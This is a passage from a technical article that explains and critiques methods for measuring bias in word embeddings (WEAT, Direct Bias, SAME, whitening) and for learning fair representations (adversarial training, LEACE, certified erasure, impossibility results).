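|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | door more male |
| | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| | woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | door more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2 | 0 | dog more male |
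| | actress, actor | −0.075 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2 | 0 | dog more female |
| bowtie, corsage | masculine, feminine | 0.017 | 2 | 0 | bowtie more male |
| | woman, masculine | −0.071 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| | girly, masculine | 0.054 | 2 | 0 | bowtie more female |

Every effect size is 2 or −2, the largest possible, because each target list holds only one word. With one word per list, the standard deviation is exactly half the gap between the two scores, so dividing the gap by it always gives 2, apart from the sign. Even the difference of 0.001 between "dog" and "cat" gets the maximum effect size. The p-values are no more informative. There are only two ways to split two words, so the formula gives 0 if the real split has the higher statistic and 0.5 if it has the lower one. Listing "boyish" before "girlish" would change the statistic from −0.042 to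 0.042, and the inconclusive result would become a male association with a p-value of 0.

Published tests use longer lists (the shortest target lists in the 2017 WEAT paper have six words), so they don't produce numbers as absurd as these. The changes of direction are more worrying. "Masculine" and "feminine" seem as reasonable as "man" and "woman", yet switching between the two pairs reverses which way "door" leans relative to "curtain". Longer lists average out some of these quirks, but someone still has to choose the words.

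Word frequency is a less visible problem. In skip-gram and GloVe vectors, frequent words tend to have longer vectors, with the squared length rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the frequency. Suppose that a word w is exactly as likely to appear near x as near y. In perfectly trained vectors its inner products with x and y are then equal, but WEAT compares cosines:

cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (1 / |w|) × (w·x / |x| − w·y / |y|)

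If w·x and w·y are equal and not zero, the association score is zero only when x and y have the same length, which requires them to be equally frequent. For example, if both inner products are 1 and the lengths of w, x and y are 1, 2 and 2.5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so a neutral word w seems more associated with x just because x is rarer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this often goes unnoticed in gender tests, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common in most texts. Words in lists of pleasant and unpleasant terms may not be. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, which seems too strong. Their proof shows only that a neutral word can get a score other than zero, but the same division by length could also shrink a real association with the more frequent word.

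Valentini and colleagues looked for the effect of frequency in real text in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* (2022). Scores from skip-gram and GloVe vectors skewed male for frequent words, even after the researchers randomly shuffled all the words in the corpus. Shuffling destroys the associations between words but preserves their frequencies, so the skew could not have come from the text's descriptions of men and women.

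The words that define the groups also affect the score, according to two studies described in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021). Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that a score's size and direction could change with the gender pair, or even with the capitalisation of the target word. In "Bad Seeds" (2021), Antoniak and Mimno examined 178 gender word pairs from earlier research. They found that the choice of pair can greatly change a measurement, and asked researchers to document their choices.

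### Repeating the measurement

Du and colleagues then checked more systematically which choices matter. They trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums, one about science and one about history, and repeated each training run with different random seeds. They scored words by three rules. The first is the difference between two cosines used in WEAT, the second is RIPA, and the third compares how many of a word's nearest neighbours lean male with how many lean female.

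Retraining the word vectors made little difference to the association scores. Agreement was above 0.6 for most words and most gender pairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.5 is poor. Agreement was lower for rare words: in the skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia, 0.01% of 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the whole vocabulary.

The words within a list also tended to agree. Du and colleagues checked whether the eight words in each of six WEAT lists, such as mathematics, family and career, gave similar results across gender pairs. Most lists passed the usual threshold, but not in every corpus. The mathematics list was consistent in the science forum but erratic in the history forum, so a list that works on one corpus may need checking again on another. Scores were also generally consistent from one gender pair to another, which seems to conflict slightly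 with the "door" example. The likely explanation is that an average over many pairs is much steadier than a result from one pair.

The three scoring rules agreed much less well, with low consistency for most words and most gender pairs. The scores from any two rules still correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92, which suggests that the rules rank words in a broadly similar order but often score a particular word differently. Changing the rule could therefore change whether "nurse" comes out as more gendered than "librarian".

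None of these checks can establish that a score is correct. A measure can pass the retraining test by giving consistent scores that are all wrong, just as bathroom scales can always read two kilos heavy.

### What the numbers on the scale mean

Researchers often use these scores to compare two embeddings, or the same embedding before and after an attempt to remove its bias. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, set out two requirements for this:

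- A score is *comparable* if its highest and lowest possible values do not depend on the attribute words. Otherwise 0.3 might be close to the maximum in one embedding and a modest value in another.
- A score is *trustworthy* if it takes its "no bias" value when, and only when, every target word is equally similar to all the groups.

WEAT's score for a single word, s(w, A, B), is trustworthy, because it is zero exactly when the word is equally similar to both attribute lists. It isn't comparable. Scale every attribute vector to length 1, and let â and b̂ be the averages of the two lists. Then

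s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × |â − b̂|

The cosine can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed |â − b̂|, the distance between the two averages. That distance depends on where a particular model places words such as "he" and "she".

WEAT's effect size has the opposite problem. Its range is the same in any embedding, so it can be compared across embeddings, but it can be zero even if both target lists lean toward men. It is undefined if every target word has the same score, because the standard deviation is then zero. This includes the case where every word is perfectly neutral, when a bias score should be clearest.

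The effect size can also fall when the bias gets worse. In the earlier worked example, "algebra", "geometry", "poetry" and "dance" scored 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, for an effect size of 1.79. Tripling the scores of "algebra" and "dance", to 0.9 and −0.9, raises the gap between mathematics and the arts from 0.4 to 1. But the spread of the scores grows even faster, so the effect size drops to 1.56. Schröder and colleagues found the same thing in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A selection of job titles in which the stereotypically male and female jobs were clearly separate had a lower effect size than one in which they overlapped slightly.

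Direct Bias always lies between 0 and 1, so its scores can be compared, but it depends on finding the right gender direction. Suppose, in two dimensions, that two male words lie at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their female counterparts at (1, −2) and (1, 2). Gender runs horizontally, with the male words on the left and the female words on the right. But the points vary more vertically, so the first principal component, which Direct Bias uses as the gender direction, is vertical. Direct Bias gives the maximum score of 1 to a word at (0, 1), although it is equally similar to both groups, and a score of 0 to a word at (−1, 0), although it is on the male side.

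Schröder and colleagues computed a gender direction for BERT from 25 word pairs and found that it mostly reflected two pairs that differed from the rest. Without those two, the direction represented the others better. Anyone using Direct Bias can check for this problem by comparing each pair's own direction with the combined one.

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) had already applied the two requirements to another score, the Mean Average Cosine distance (MAC). MAC averages the distances between group words and all the attribute words without comparing one group with another, so it can indicate bias merely because all the vectors lie close together. The paper proposed a replacement, SAME, which averages |cos(w, â − b̂)| over the target words.

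| Score | Comparable | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, single word | no | yes |
| WEAT, effect size | yes | no |
| Direct Bias | yes | no |
| MAC | no | no |
| SAME | yes | yes |

Meeting both requirements doesn't make SAME accurate. The researchers trained 330 versions of BERT on sentences about 258 occupations, setting the proportion of male pronouns for each occupation. They then used R², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit and 0 for none, to measure how well each score recovered those proportions. SAME averaged about 0.4 but varied widely between models, while Direct Bias averaged about 0.1 and MAC about 0. WEAT's single-word score did exactly as well as SAME's, because within one model the two differ only by a constant factor. Someone also has to choose SAME's attribute words, so it has the "door" problem too.

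The trustworthiness requirement is also strict. One slightly biased word makes a whole list biased under this definition, and hardly any word in a real embedding will be exactly equidistant from two groups. This standard is sensible for checking whether an attempt to remove bias has missed anything. It matters less for WEAT's original purpose of showing that associations exist, and Schröder and colleagues accept that WEAT is still useful for that.

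### Averages of averages

When each attribute list has eight words, every target word has sixteen cosines. WEAT reduces these to one score before measuring any spread. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023, *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*) object that this discards most of the variation and creates false confidence.

They supported their argument with simulated data. They drew 256 cosine distances at random from one normal distribution to represent the distances between sixteen target words and sixteen attribute words, so any pattern was due to chance. The standard deviation was 0.08, about what they had seen among neutral words. One sample, which they chose because it was unusual, had an effect size of 1.27, well above the conventional 0.8 for a large effect. Yet the raw distances differed little between the two target lists, with 95% confidence intervals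 for the difference of 0.005 to 0.061 for one attribute list and −0.03 to 0.009 for the other.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak add that about 38% of such random samples have an effect size at least this extreme. That figure can't be right, because with sixteen interchangeable words the share should be about 1%. So the example isn't evidence that WEAT's permutation test gives too many false positives, though it does illustrate how a large effect size can occur with a very small difference in distance.

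The averaging also makes the effect size depend on the length of the attribute lists. Longer lists average away more of the noise, which shrinks the standard deviation in the denominator and raises the effect size. With the same amount of noise, a real gap of 0.02 between the target lists would give a medium effect size of about 0.5 with eight words in each attribute list and a large one of about 0.8 with 25.

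The p-value also does not account for the choice of attribute words. The permutation test reshuffles the target words but keeps the attribute words fixed, so other, equally sensible attribute words could give a different answer even when the p-value is low.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead use a Bayesian model that treats every cosine distance as a separate observation. For each group word, such as "muslim", it estimates four average distances: to stereotypes about that group, to stereotypes about other groups, to ordinary words for human traits and activities, and to unrelated words such as "ballpark". It assumes that the averages for individual words vary around a common average, which pulls estimates based on little data toward it. The model gives a range of plausible values for each average.

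The comparison with neutral words is important. An earlier study that used MAC treated an average similarity of 0.14 between religious terms and stereotypes in a Reddit embedding as a sign of bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that about 44% of the similarities between religious terms and neutral words were further from zero than that.

With the standard word lists, the ranges were wide and the differences mostly small. In all three embeddings (Google News, GloVe and Reddit), a religion's words were not systematically closer to stereotypes about that religion than to stereotypes about other religions. The Reddit embedding gave no reason to think there was a systematic difference for mathematics and the arts. In the same embedding, gender words were much closer to stereotyped occupations than to neutral words, with distances of about 0.6 and 0.9, but they were about as close to the other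 gender's occupations as to their own.

They conclude that short word lists usually give no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the embeddings are unbiased. Even for flowers and insects, where hardly anyone doubts the association, the differences from neutral words were very small. Small differences can also matter, because a program that ranks documents by cosine will put one document above another even if their scores differ only slightly.

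### When all the vectors are crowded together

All of these scores except RIPA rely on the cosine, which is easiest to interpret when vectors spread out fairly evenly in all directions. In many models the vectors are spread unevenly, a property called anisotropy. Ono and colleagues took 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models and computed the average cosine between them. It was 0.059 in word2vec, 0.821 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2, which means that almost any two vectors in GPT-2 point in nearly the same direction.

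For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second numbers, but their cosine is 0.98 because they share a large first number. If the first number is nearly the same for every word, it carries no information about any of them but still largely determines every cosine.

Crowding also limits how large WEAT's single-word score can be. If two attribute words have a cosine of 0.997, the distance between their scaled vectors is √(2 − 2 × 0.997), or about 0.08, and no word can score higher than that. As in the earlier worked example, shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not change the effect size. But a distortion that compresses the differences for some words more than for others can hide or exaggerate an association.

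Ono and colleagues try to undo the crowding with a method called ZCA whitening:

1. Run up to 100,000 samples of text from Wikipedia through the model and compute the average vector, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction.
2. Subtract μ from the vector x of each word in the test. This removes whatever all the vectors have in common.
3. Along each principal direction, divide by the square root of the variance, after adding a constant of 0.001 to avoid dividing by almost zero. Directions with a lot of variation shrink and those with little variation stretch.
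4. Run WEAT on the new vectors.

Leaving out the small constant, steps 2 and 3 amount to

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Several transformations would even out the variance, but this one moves the vectors the least on average. Afterwards the average cosine was between 0.001 and 0.040 in every model.

Running the ten original WEAT tests on all seven models before and after whitening gave 70 pairs of results. Twelve results were statistically significant only before whitening, ten were significant only after, and 48 did not change in significance. Seven of the 48 were significant both times but changed by more than 0.5. The last two columns below show the rank correlation between cosines and people's similarity ratings, for pairs of words and pairs of sentences. SimCSE is a method of further training that makes models better at comparing sentences.

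| Model | Average cosine before | Results lost | Results gained | Word similarity (WordSim-353) | Sentence similarity (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | 1 | 3 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.475 | 2 | 1 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.845 → 0.811 |
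| BERT | 0.821 | 3 | 2 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0 | 1 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 2 | 3 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |

Crowding alone doesn't predict how many results whitening will change. RoBERTa is almost as crowded as GPT-2, yet only one of its ten results changed status, compared with three in word2vec, the least crowded model.

Eight of the twelve losses were in tests of race. In GloVe, one association between European-American names and pleasantness fell from 0.95 to 0.24, and BERT lost its association in all three race tests. The eight losses are not independent, because they come from five models and the three tests are variations on the same comparison. Some were also narrow. In the SimCSE version of BERT, an effect fell from 0.50 to 0.32, which was enough to count as a loss. In the SimCSE version of RoBERTa, by contrast,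 all three race effects grew.

Most of the gains were elsewhere, including four in the two uncontroversial tests, one on flowers and insects and the other on instruments and weapons. GPT-2's effect size for associating instruments, rather than weapons, with pleasantness went from −0.87 to 1.05. The negative value would mean that weapons are more pleasant than instruments, and it counted as "not significant" only because the test looks for an association in one direction.

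Whitening also changed the sign of GPT-2's scores on two gender tests. The score for associating men with mathematics rather than the arts went from −0.58 to 0.69, and the one for science went from −0.54 to 0.81. Ono and colleagues take this to suggest that severe crowding can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. The gender tests are weak evidence for this because neither result was significant before or after whitening (both are among the 48 that kept their status). The weapons result is much better evidence.

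### Is whitening a correction?

There is a good case for calling whitening a correction for GPT-2, because it improved results on two checks that measure something other than the bias in question. The model's cosines went from a poor guide to similarity to a fairly good one, and the test with weapons began to give a believable answer.

Results on the same checks are mixed for the other models. Ono and colleagues used three similarity benchmarks (the third, SimLex-999, also uses pairs of words), which makes 21 comparisons. Whitening significantly improved 11, worsened 5 and made no significant difference to 5. Word2vec got worse on two of the three benchmarks. Neither SimCSE model improved significantly on any, and both got worse at comparing sentences. In the SimCSE version of RoBERTa, whitening also reduced the association between instruments and pleasantness from 1.47 to 0.15. That should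 count against whitening if gaining the same association in GPT-2 counts in its favour.

The benchmarks can't show what happened in the race tests, because they measure whether words such as "car" and "automobile" are close together, not whether first names are in the right place relative to pleasant words. Whitening shrinks the directions in which vectors vary most and stretches those in which they vary least, some of which may be mostly noise. The race associations may have been artefacts of crowding, or real associations in the directions that whitening shrinks. Ono and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear.

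Whitening also introduces new choices. They estimated the covariance from one corpus and used one value for the small constant, and they did not test how much the results depend on either. For a heavily crowded model like GPT-2, these choices seem minor compared with the problem whitening helps to fix. For word2vec and the SimCSE models, whitening looks more like another choice that can change the conclusion, as the choice of attribute words can.

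Which cosines to use also depends on the purpose of the measurement. If an employer's software ranks CVs by the cosines of the original vectors, those are the cosines that affect applicants, however crowded the space is. A researcher who wants to know what a model has learned about names has more reason to look at the whitened ones. Ono and colleagues recommend publishing both results, partly so that a developer can't cite an association's disappearance after whitening as evidence that the model has improved.

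## Can a representation be made fair for every later use?

The scores described so far measure particular associations, such as the one between "nurse" and "she". The more ambitious goal of fair representation learning is to remove all information about group membership from the vectors, so that a system built on them cannot use that information to discriminate. If that worked, one organisation could prepare the data carefully and nobody would need to check each later use.

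In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagined an impartial party that turns people's records into new representations and a vendor, such as a bank, that makes its decisions from those representations alone. They hoped this would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

Their method describes each person by their closeness to K prototypes, which are points that the program learns, each standing for a type of person. Everyone gets K probabilities that add up to 1, with higher ones for closer prototypes. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

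L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

L_z is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, summed over the prototypes. L_x is the error in reconstructing the original records from the probabilities, and L_y is the error in predicting the outcome. The three weights determine how much accuracy to give up for parity.

When L_z is zero, any weighted sum of the probabilities has the same average in both groups, but other scores may have different averages. Suppose there are two prototypes, half of group A gets the probabilities (1, 0), the other half gets (0, 1), and everyone in group B gets (0.5, 0.5). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), yet a vendor who accepts people whose first probability is above 0.9 accepts half of group A and nobody from group B. Zemel and colleagues say that their proof relies on linear classification, so the promise about "any" algorithm was too strong for a vendor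 who sees the probabilities themselves.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses adversarial training instead. An encoder network turns each person's record into a vector, and an adversary network learns to predict the person's group from that vector. Training alternates between updating the adversary to improve its predictions and updating the encoder to make them worse, while keeping the vectors useful for classification or for reconstructing the records.

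They tried this on the insurance claims and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (over or under 70) as the group. They trained the encoder, froze it, and then trained classifiers with no fairness constraint to predict ten kinds of insurance claim that the encoder had not been trained on. Of the five approaches they compared, theirs came closest to equalized odds on seven of the ten tasks. On average, its gap was about 20% smaller than the gap for classifiers trained on the raw records. Some fairness carried over to the new tasks, but on one of them the differences in false positive and false negative rates still added up to 0.439.

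### Leakage and the best possible probe

Leakage is how well someone could predict group membership from a representation. Researchers measure it by training a classifier, called a probe, on vectors labelled by group and testing it on new vectors. The most useful score for a probe is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of group A and the share of group B that it identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 regardless of the groups' sizes.

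Balanced accuracy is useful because it leads to a guarantee. Let R be any set of possible vectors, and let P_A(R) and P_B(R) be the shares of each group whose vectors fall in R. The total variation distance between the groups is the largest difference that any such set can produce:

d = maximum over R of | P_A(R) − P_B(R) |

The total variation distance d between the two groups' distributions of vectors is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A classifier that uses only the vectors accepts everyone whose vector falls in some set R. Its parity gap, the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, is |P_A(R) − P_B(R)|, where P_A(R) and P_B(R) are the fractions of groups A and B whose vectors fall in R. This gap can't exceed d.

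A probe also amounts to a choice of set. It labels everyone in R as group A and everyone else as group B, so it is right about a share P_A(R) of group A and a share 1 − P_B(R) of group B:

balanced accuracy = (1 + P_A(R) − P_B(R)) / 2

The best possible probe uses the set of vectors on which the two groups' shares differ most, by d, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + d) / 2. If that accuracy is 0.6, d is 0.2, and no classifier built on the vectors alone can have a parity gap above 0.2. A bank using such a classifier that accepts 50% of group A must accept at least 30% of group B, even if it is trying to discriminate. Madras and colleagues prove this bound for their adversary, whose training objective equals twice its balanced accuracy minus 1. They prove a similar bound for equalized odds, for which the adversary must also receive each person's true outcome.

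The guarantee holds only for the best possible probe, so a low score may only mean that the probe is weak. An actual probe gives a lower bound on d, equal to 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A high score therefore proves that there is leakage, but a score of 0.5 shows only that d is at least zero, which is true of every representation. In the two-prototype example, logistic regression would do no better than guessing because the groups have the same average vector, but a probe that checks whether either number is above 0.9 would identify everyone's group, so d is 1.

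Plain accuracy is even harder to interpret. When Madras and colleagues trained a new probe on their finished vectors, it predicted the age group with an accuracy of 0.761, compared with 0.787 for vectors made without any fairness objective. Always guessing the larger group would score about 0.74, but the probe's small margin over that score doesn't show that little leakage remains. With groups of 74% and 26%, an accuracy of 0.761 is compatible with a balanced accuracy anywhere between 0.54 and 0.84. The worst parity gap this probe could demonstrate is therefore between 0.08 and 0.68.

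### What parity costs in accuracy

Even a representation with no leakage has a price when base rates differ, as Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Take the base rates from the screening example at the start, where 50% of group A and 20% of group B were suitable. Under exact parity the tool shortlists the same share r of each group. If it shortlists 35%, it must miss at least 15% of group A, who were suitable, and wrongly shortlist at least 15% of group B. In general, its error rate in a group is at least the difference between r and the base rate, so

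error in A + error in B ≥ |0.5 − r| + |r − 0.2| ≥ 0.3

The choice of r only moves the unavoidable errors from one group to the other, and at least one group must have an error rate of 0.15 or more. Approximate parity lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates. With a parity gap of 0.1, the sum must be at least 0.2. If the total variation distance between the distributions of the two groups' vectors is d, the sum must be at least 0.3 − d for every classifier built on those vectors.

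This rules out a near-perfect tool, but it doesn't necessarily make an ordinary one worse. Even without satisfying parity, the tool in the screening example was wrong about 20% of each group, so its error rates added up to 0.4.

Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on American census data, where the task was to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, so the total error under exact parity is at least 0.197.

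| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Men's error + women's error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

An adversary weight of 5 removed more than four fifths of the parity gap and raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely reduced the gap further. The results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the total error was already above the theorem's lower bound of 0.197 with no adversary. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the errors rose, and a better training method might have avoided some of the increase.

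"Error" here also means disagreement with the recorded outcome, so if biased managers supplied the record, some of the measured loss of accuracy may reflect better predictions.

### Gender without the gender direction

A test that checks for bias in only one place is weak. Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a method for removing the gender bias they measured, which deletes the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along the gender direction. Another method, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors that concentrate gender information in a single number, which users can then drop. Both methods do very well when bias is measured by how close words are to the gender direction.

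Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked whether they could still recover the old grouping of words. They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 words that had leaned most toward "he" or "she" (2,500 each) and tested it on the other 4,000. They also clustered the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups without using gender labels, and compared each profession's original lean with the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

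| Test | Bolukbasi's method: before → after | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Clusters matching the old grouping | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Professions: correlation of original lean with male neighbours | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

The two groups of words are the same size, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are about the same. A score of 88.88% means the total variation distance between formerly male and formerly female words is still at least 0.78.

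Gonen and Goldberg explain that debiasing moves "nurse" away from "she" but leaves it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were before. The researchers worry that a classifier trained on past hiring decisions could learn to favour words that are implicitly male without ever using "he" or "she".

Some of the recovered information may be ordinary meaning. The most gendered words in one of the embeddings included "breastfeeding" and "training camp", and a classifier could do well on such words by recognising childcare and sport. An embedding that no longer grouped sports words together would be a bad one. The experiment shows that a score of zero along the gender direction is poor evidence that the information has gone, but it does not show that a hiring system would use what remains.

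### Linear concept erasure

Later methods try to remove everything that a linear classifier could use to predict the group. The early ones repeatedly trained such a classifier and deleted the direction it relied on, which often took dozens of rounds and destroyed a lot of unrelated information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) gives a formula that removes this information in one step.

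They first prove that a linear predictor of the group can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average vector. This holds for all convex losses, which include the losses normally used to train linear classifiers. Half of the proof is short. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average vector. So if all the groups share one average vector, the predictor can't beat giving everyone the same answer.

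LEACE then makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and W is a whitening matrix, which evens out the variance, as in Ono and colleagues' correction for crowding. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that separates the groups' averages, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With two groups, the formula removes a single direction. No other linear edit that equalises the averages has a smaller mean squared change.

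Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about gender from BERT vectors for short biographies. The accuracy of linear probes for gender fell to chance, while accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the difference rose to 0.158. Most later users would train their own classifier, so 0.158 is the more relevant figure.

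The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers. In the two-prototype example, the groups don't overlap at all, but their averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain group membership in encrypted form.

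Even a linear classifier can accept two groups at different rates when their averages are equal. In the example, "accept if the first number is above 0.9" is a linear score with a cut-off, and it accepts half of group A and none of group B. Belrose and colleagues list statistical parity for linear classifiers among the consequences of their theorem, but equal averages guarantee only equal average scores, and the share of each group above a cut-off can still differ.

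He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the averages are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the eraser. A linear probe trained and tested on those data will automatically score 0.5, so the result is no evidence about new people.

He and colleagues also identify a problem that better testing can't fix. They prove that if base rates differ between groups, the vectors can't have equal group averages both overall and among people with the same outcome, unless they lose all linear information about the outcome. For example, suppose a linear score averages 1 for suitable applicants and 0 for unsuitable ones, in both groups. If the base rate of suitable applicants is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, the groups' overall averages are also 0.5 and 0.2, and erasure has to make them equal. Adding 0.3 to every score in group B would do this, but members of group B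 would then score 0.3 higher on average than equally suitable members of group A.

In their main example, a hospital shares vectors for 19,237 chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but it doesn't want to reveal which patients had a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe given only the vectors predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have.

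He and colleagues therefore propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each outcome. It recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE, and leakage among patients with the same diagnosis was similar. But it gives up overall parity, because anything that predicts the diagnosis also helps predict the tube. For a hiring tool, choosing between the two versions roughly means choosing between statistical parity and equalized odds.

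### Nonlinear erasure and certificates

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described erasure against nonlinear classifiers as largely an open problem, and several groups have worked on it since. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, map the vectors into a space where nonlinear patterns become linear, then repeatedly remove the directions that best predict the group. They work gradually to see how much usefulness the vectors lose at each step, and find that the loss is smaller for more capable models, whose vectors separate different concepts more cleanly. *MANCE* (2026) can be added to such methods to keep the edited vectors close to the region where natural ones lie, which limits damage to other information.

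According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees. The paper proposes training an encoder to make its output statistically independent of the group, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from that output and the group label. Full independence means that d is zero, so it would protect against every classifier, linear or not. But training only approximates independence, and checking how closely again requires finding the best probe.

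Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, build the check into the method:

1. The user chooses the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ.
2. The program trains an encoder on most of the data, along with an adversary that predicts the group from the vectors.
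3. It measures the adversary's parity gap on data that it held back, and computes a confidence interval.
4. If the whole interval is within ε, it releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't test another encoder on the same held-back data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

Luo and colleagues tested this on three datasets of census and health records with δ = 0.1, training 20 encoders for each setting. The parity gap stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time. Several older methods, including the one by Madras and colleagues, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% failure rate, since even 20 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%, so the main support for the guarantee is the proof.

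The proof assumes the best possible adversary, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is an approximation. The confidence interval accounts for chance error in measuring this adversary's gap, but not for the possibility that a better adversary could be trained.

An earlier method, FARE, restricts the representation to a limited set of values. If there are few enough values, d can be calculated by counting how often each one occurs in each group. If three values cover 50%, 30% and 20% of group A and 40%, 30% and 30% of group B, then d is half the sum of the differences, or 0.1. Luo and colleagues found that FARE also kept within its limits, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than users wanted, and its predictions tended to be less accurate. Where the stakes are high, a loose limit that doesn't depend on a trained adversary may still be the better choice.

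### Later populations and later tasks

All these certificates rest on the assumption that the people in later uses resemble those in the original data. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no useful representation can guarantee parity without some assumption of this kind. If a classifier accepts some people and rejects others, it must either accept some people in group A and reject some in group B, or the reverse. A population made up of only those people has a parity gap of 1. A representation can therefore guarantee parity for every population only if it forces the same decision for everyone.

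Such a population is extreme, and ordinary changes do less damage. If the distribution of each group's vectors shifts by a total variation distance of at most t, then d rises by at most 2t. For example, if d = 0.1 and each group shifts by 0.05, the parity gap is still at most 0.2. But the designer rarely knows how large the shift will be.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a designer whose data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants from those groups. The example is slightly misleading because parity compares the groups' acceptance rates, so changing the groups' sizes would not affect it. The guarantee fails if the branch attracts different kinds of people from each group, such as students from one and pensioners from the other.

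A representation cannot guarantee equalized odds for every later use, even when the population stays the same. Suppose the vectors allow perfect prediction of who would make a good nurse or a good lorry driver. Among people unsuited to nursing, 40% of group A and 10% of group B would be good drivers. An employer who hired nurses with the driving classifier would have a false positive rate of 40% for group A and 10% for group B. The designer could prevent this only by removing information that a haulage company needs to choose drivers.

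Lechner and colleagues prove a general version for two tasks that have the same population but different correct answers for some people, with unequal base rates in at least one task. Even if both tasks are known in advance, no representation can both allow perfect accuracy on each task and ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for each task. The authors overlook one trivial exception, in which the second task is the exact reverse of the first.

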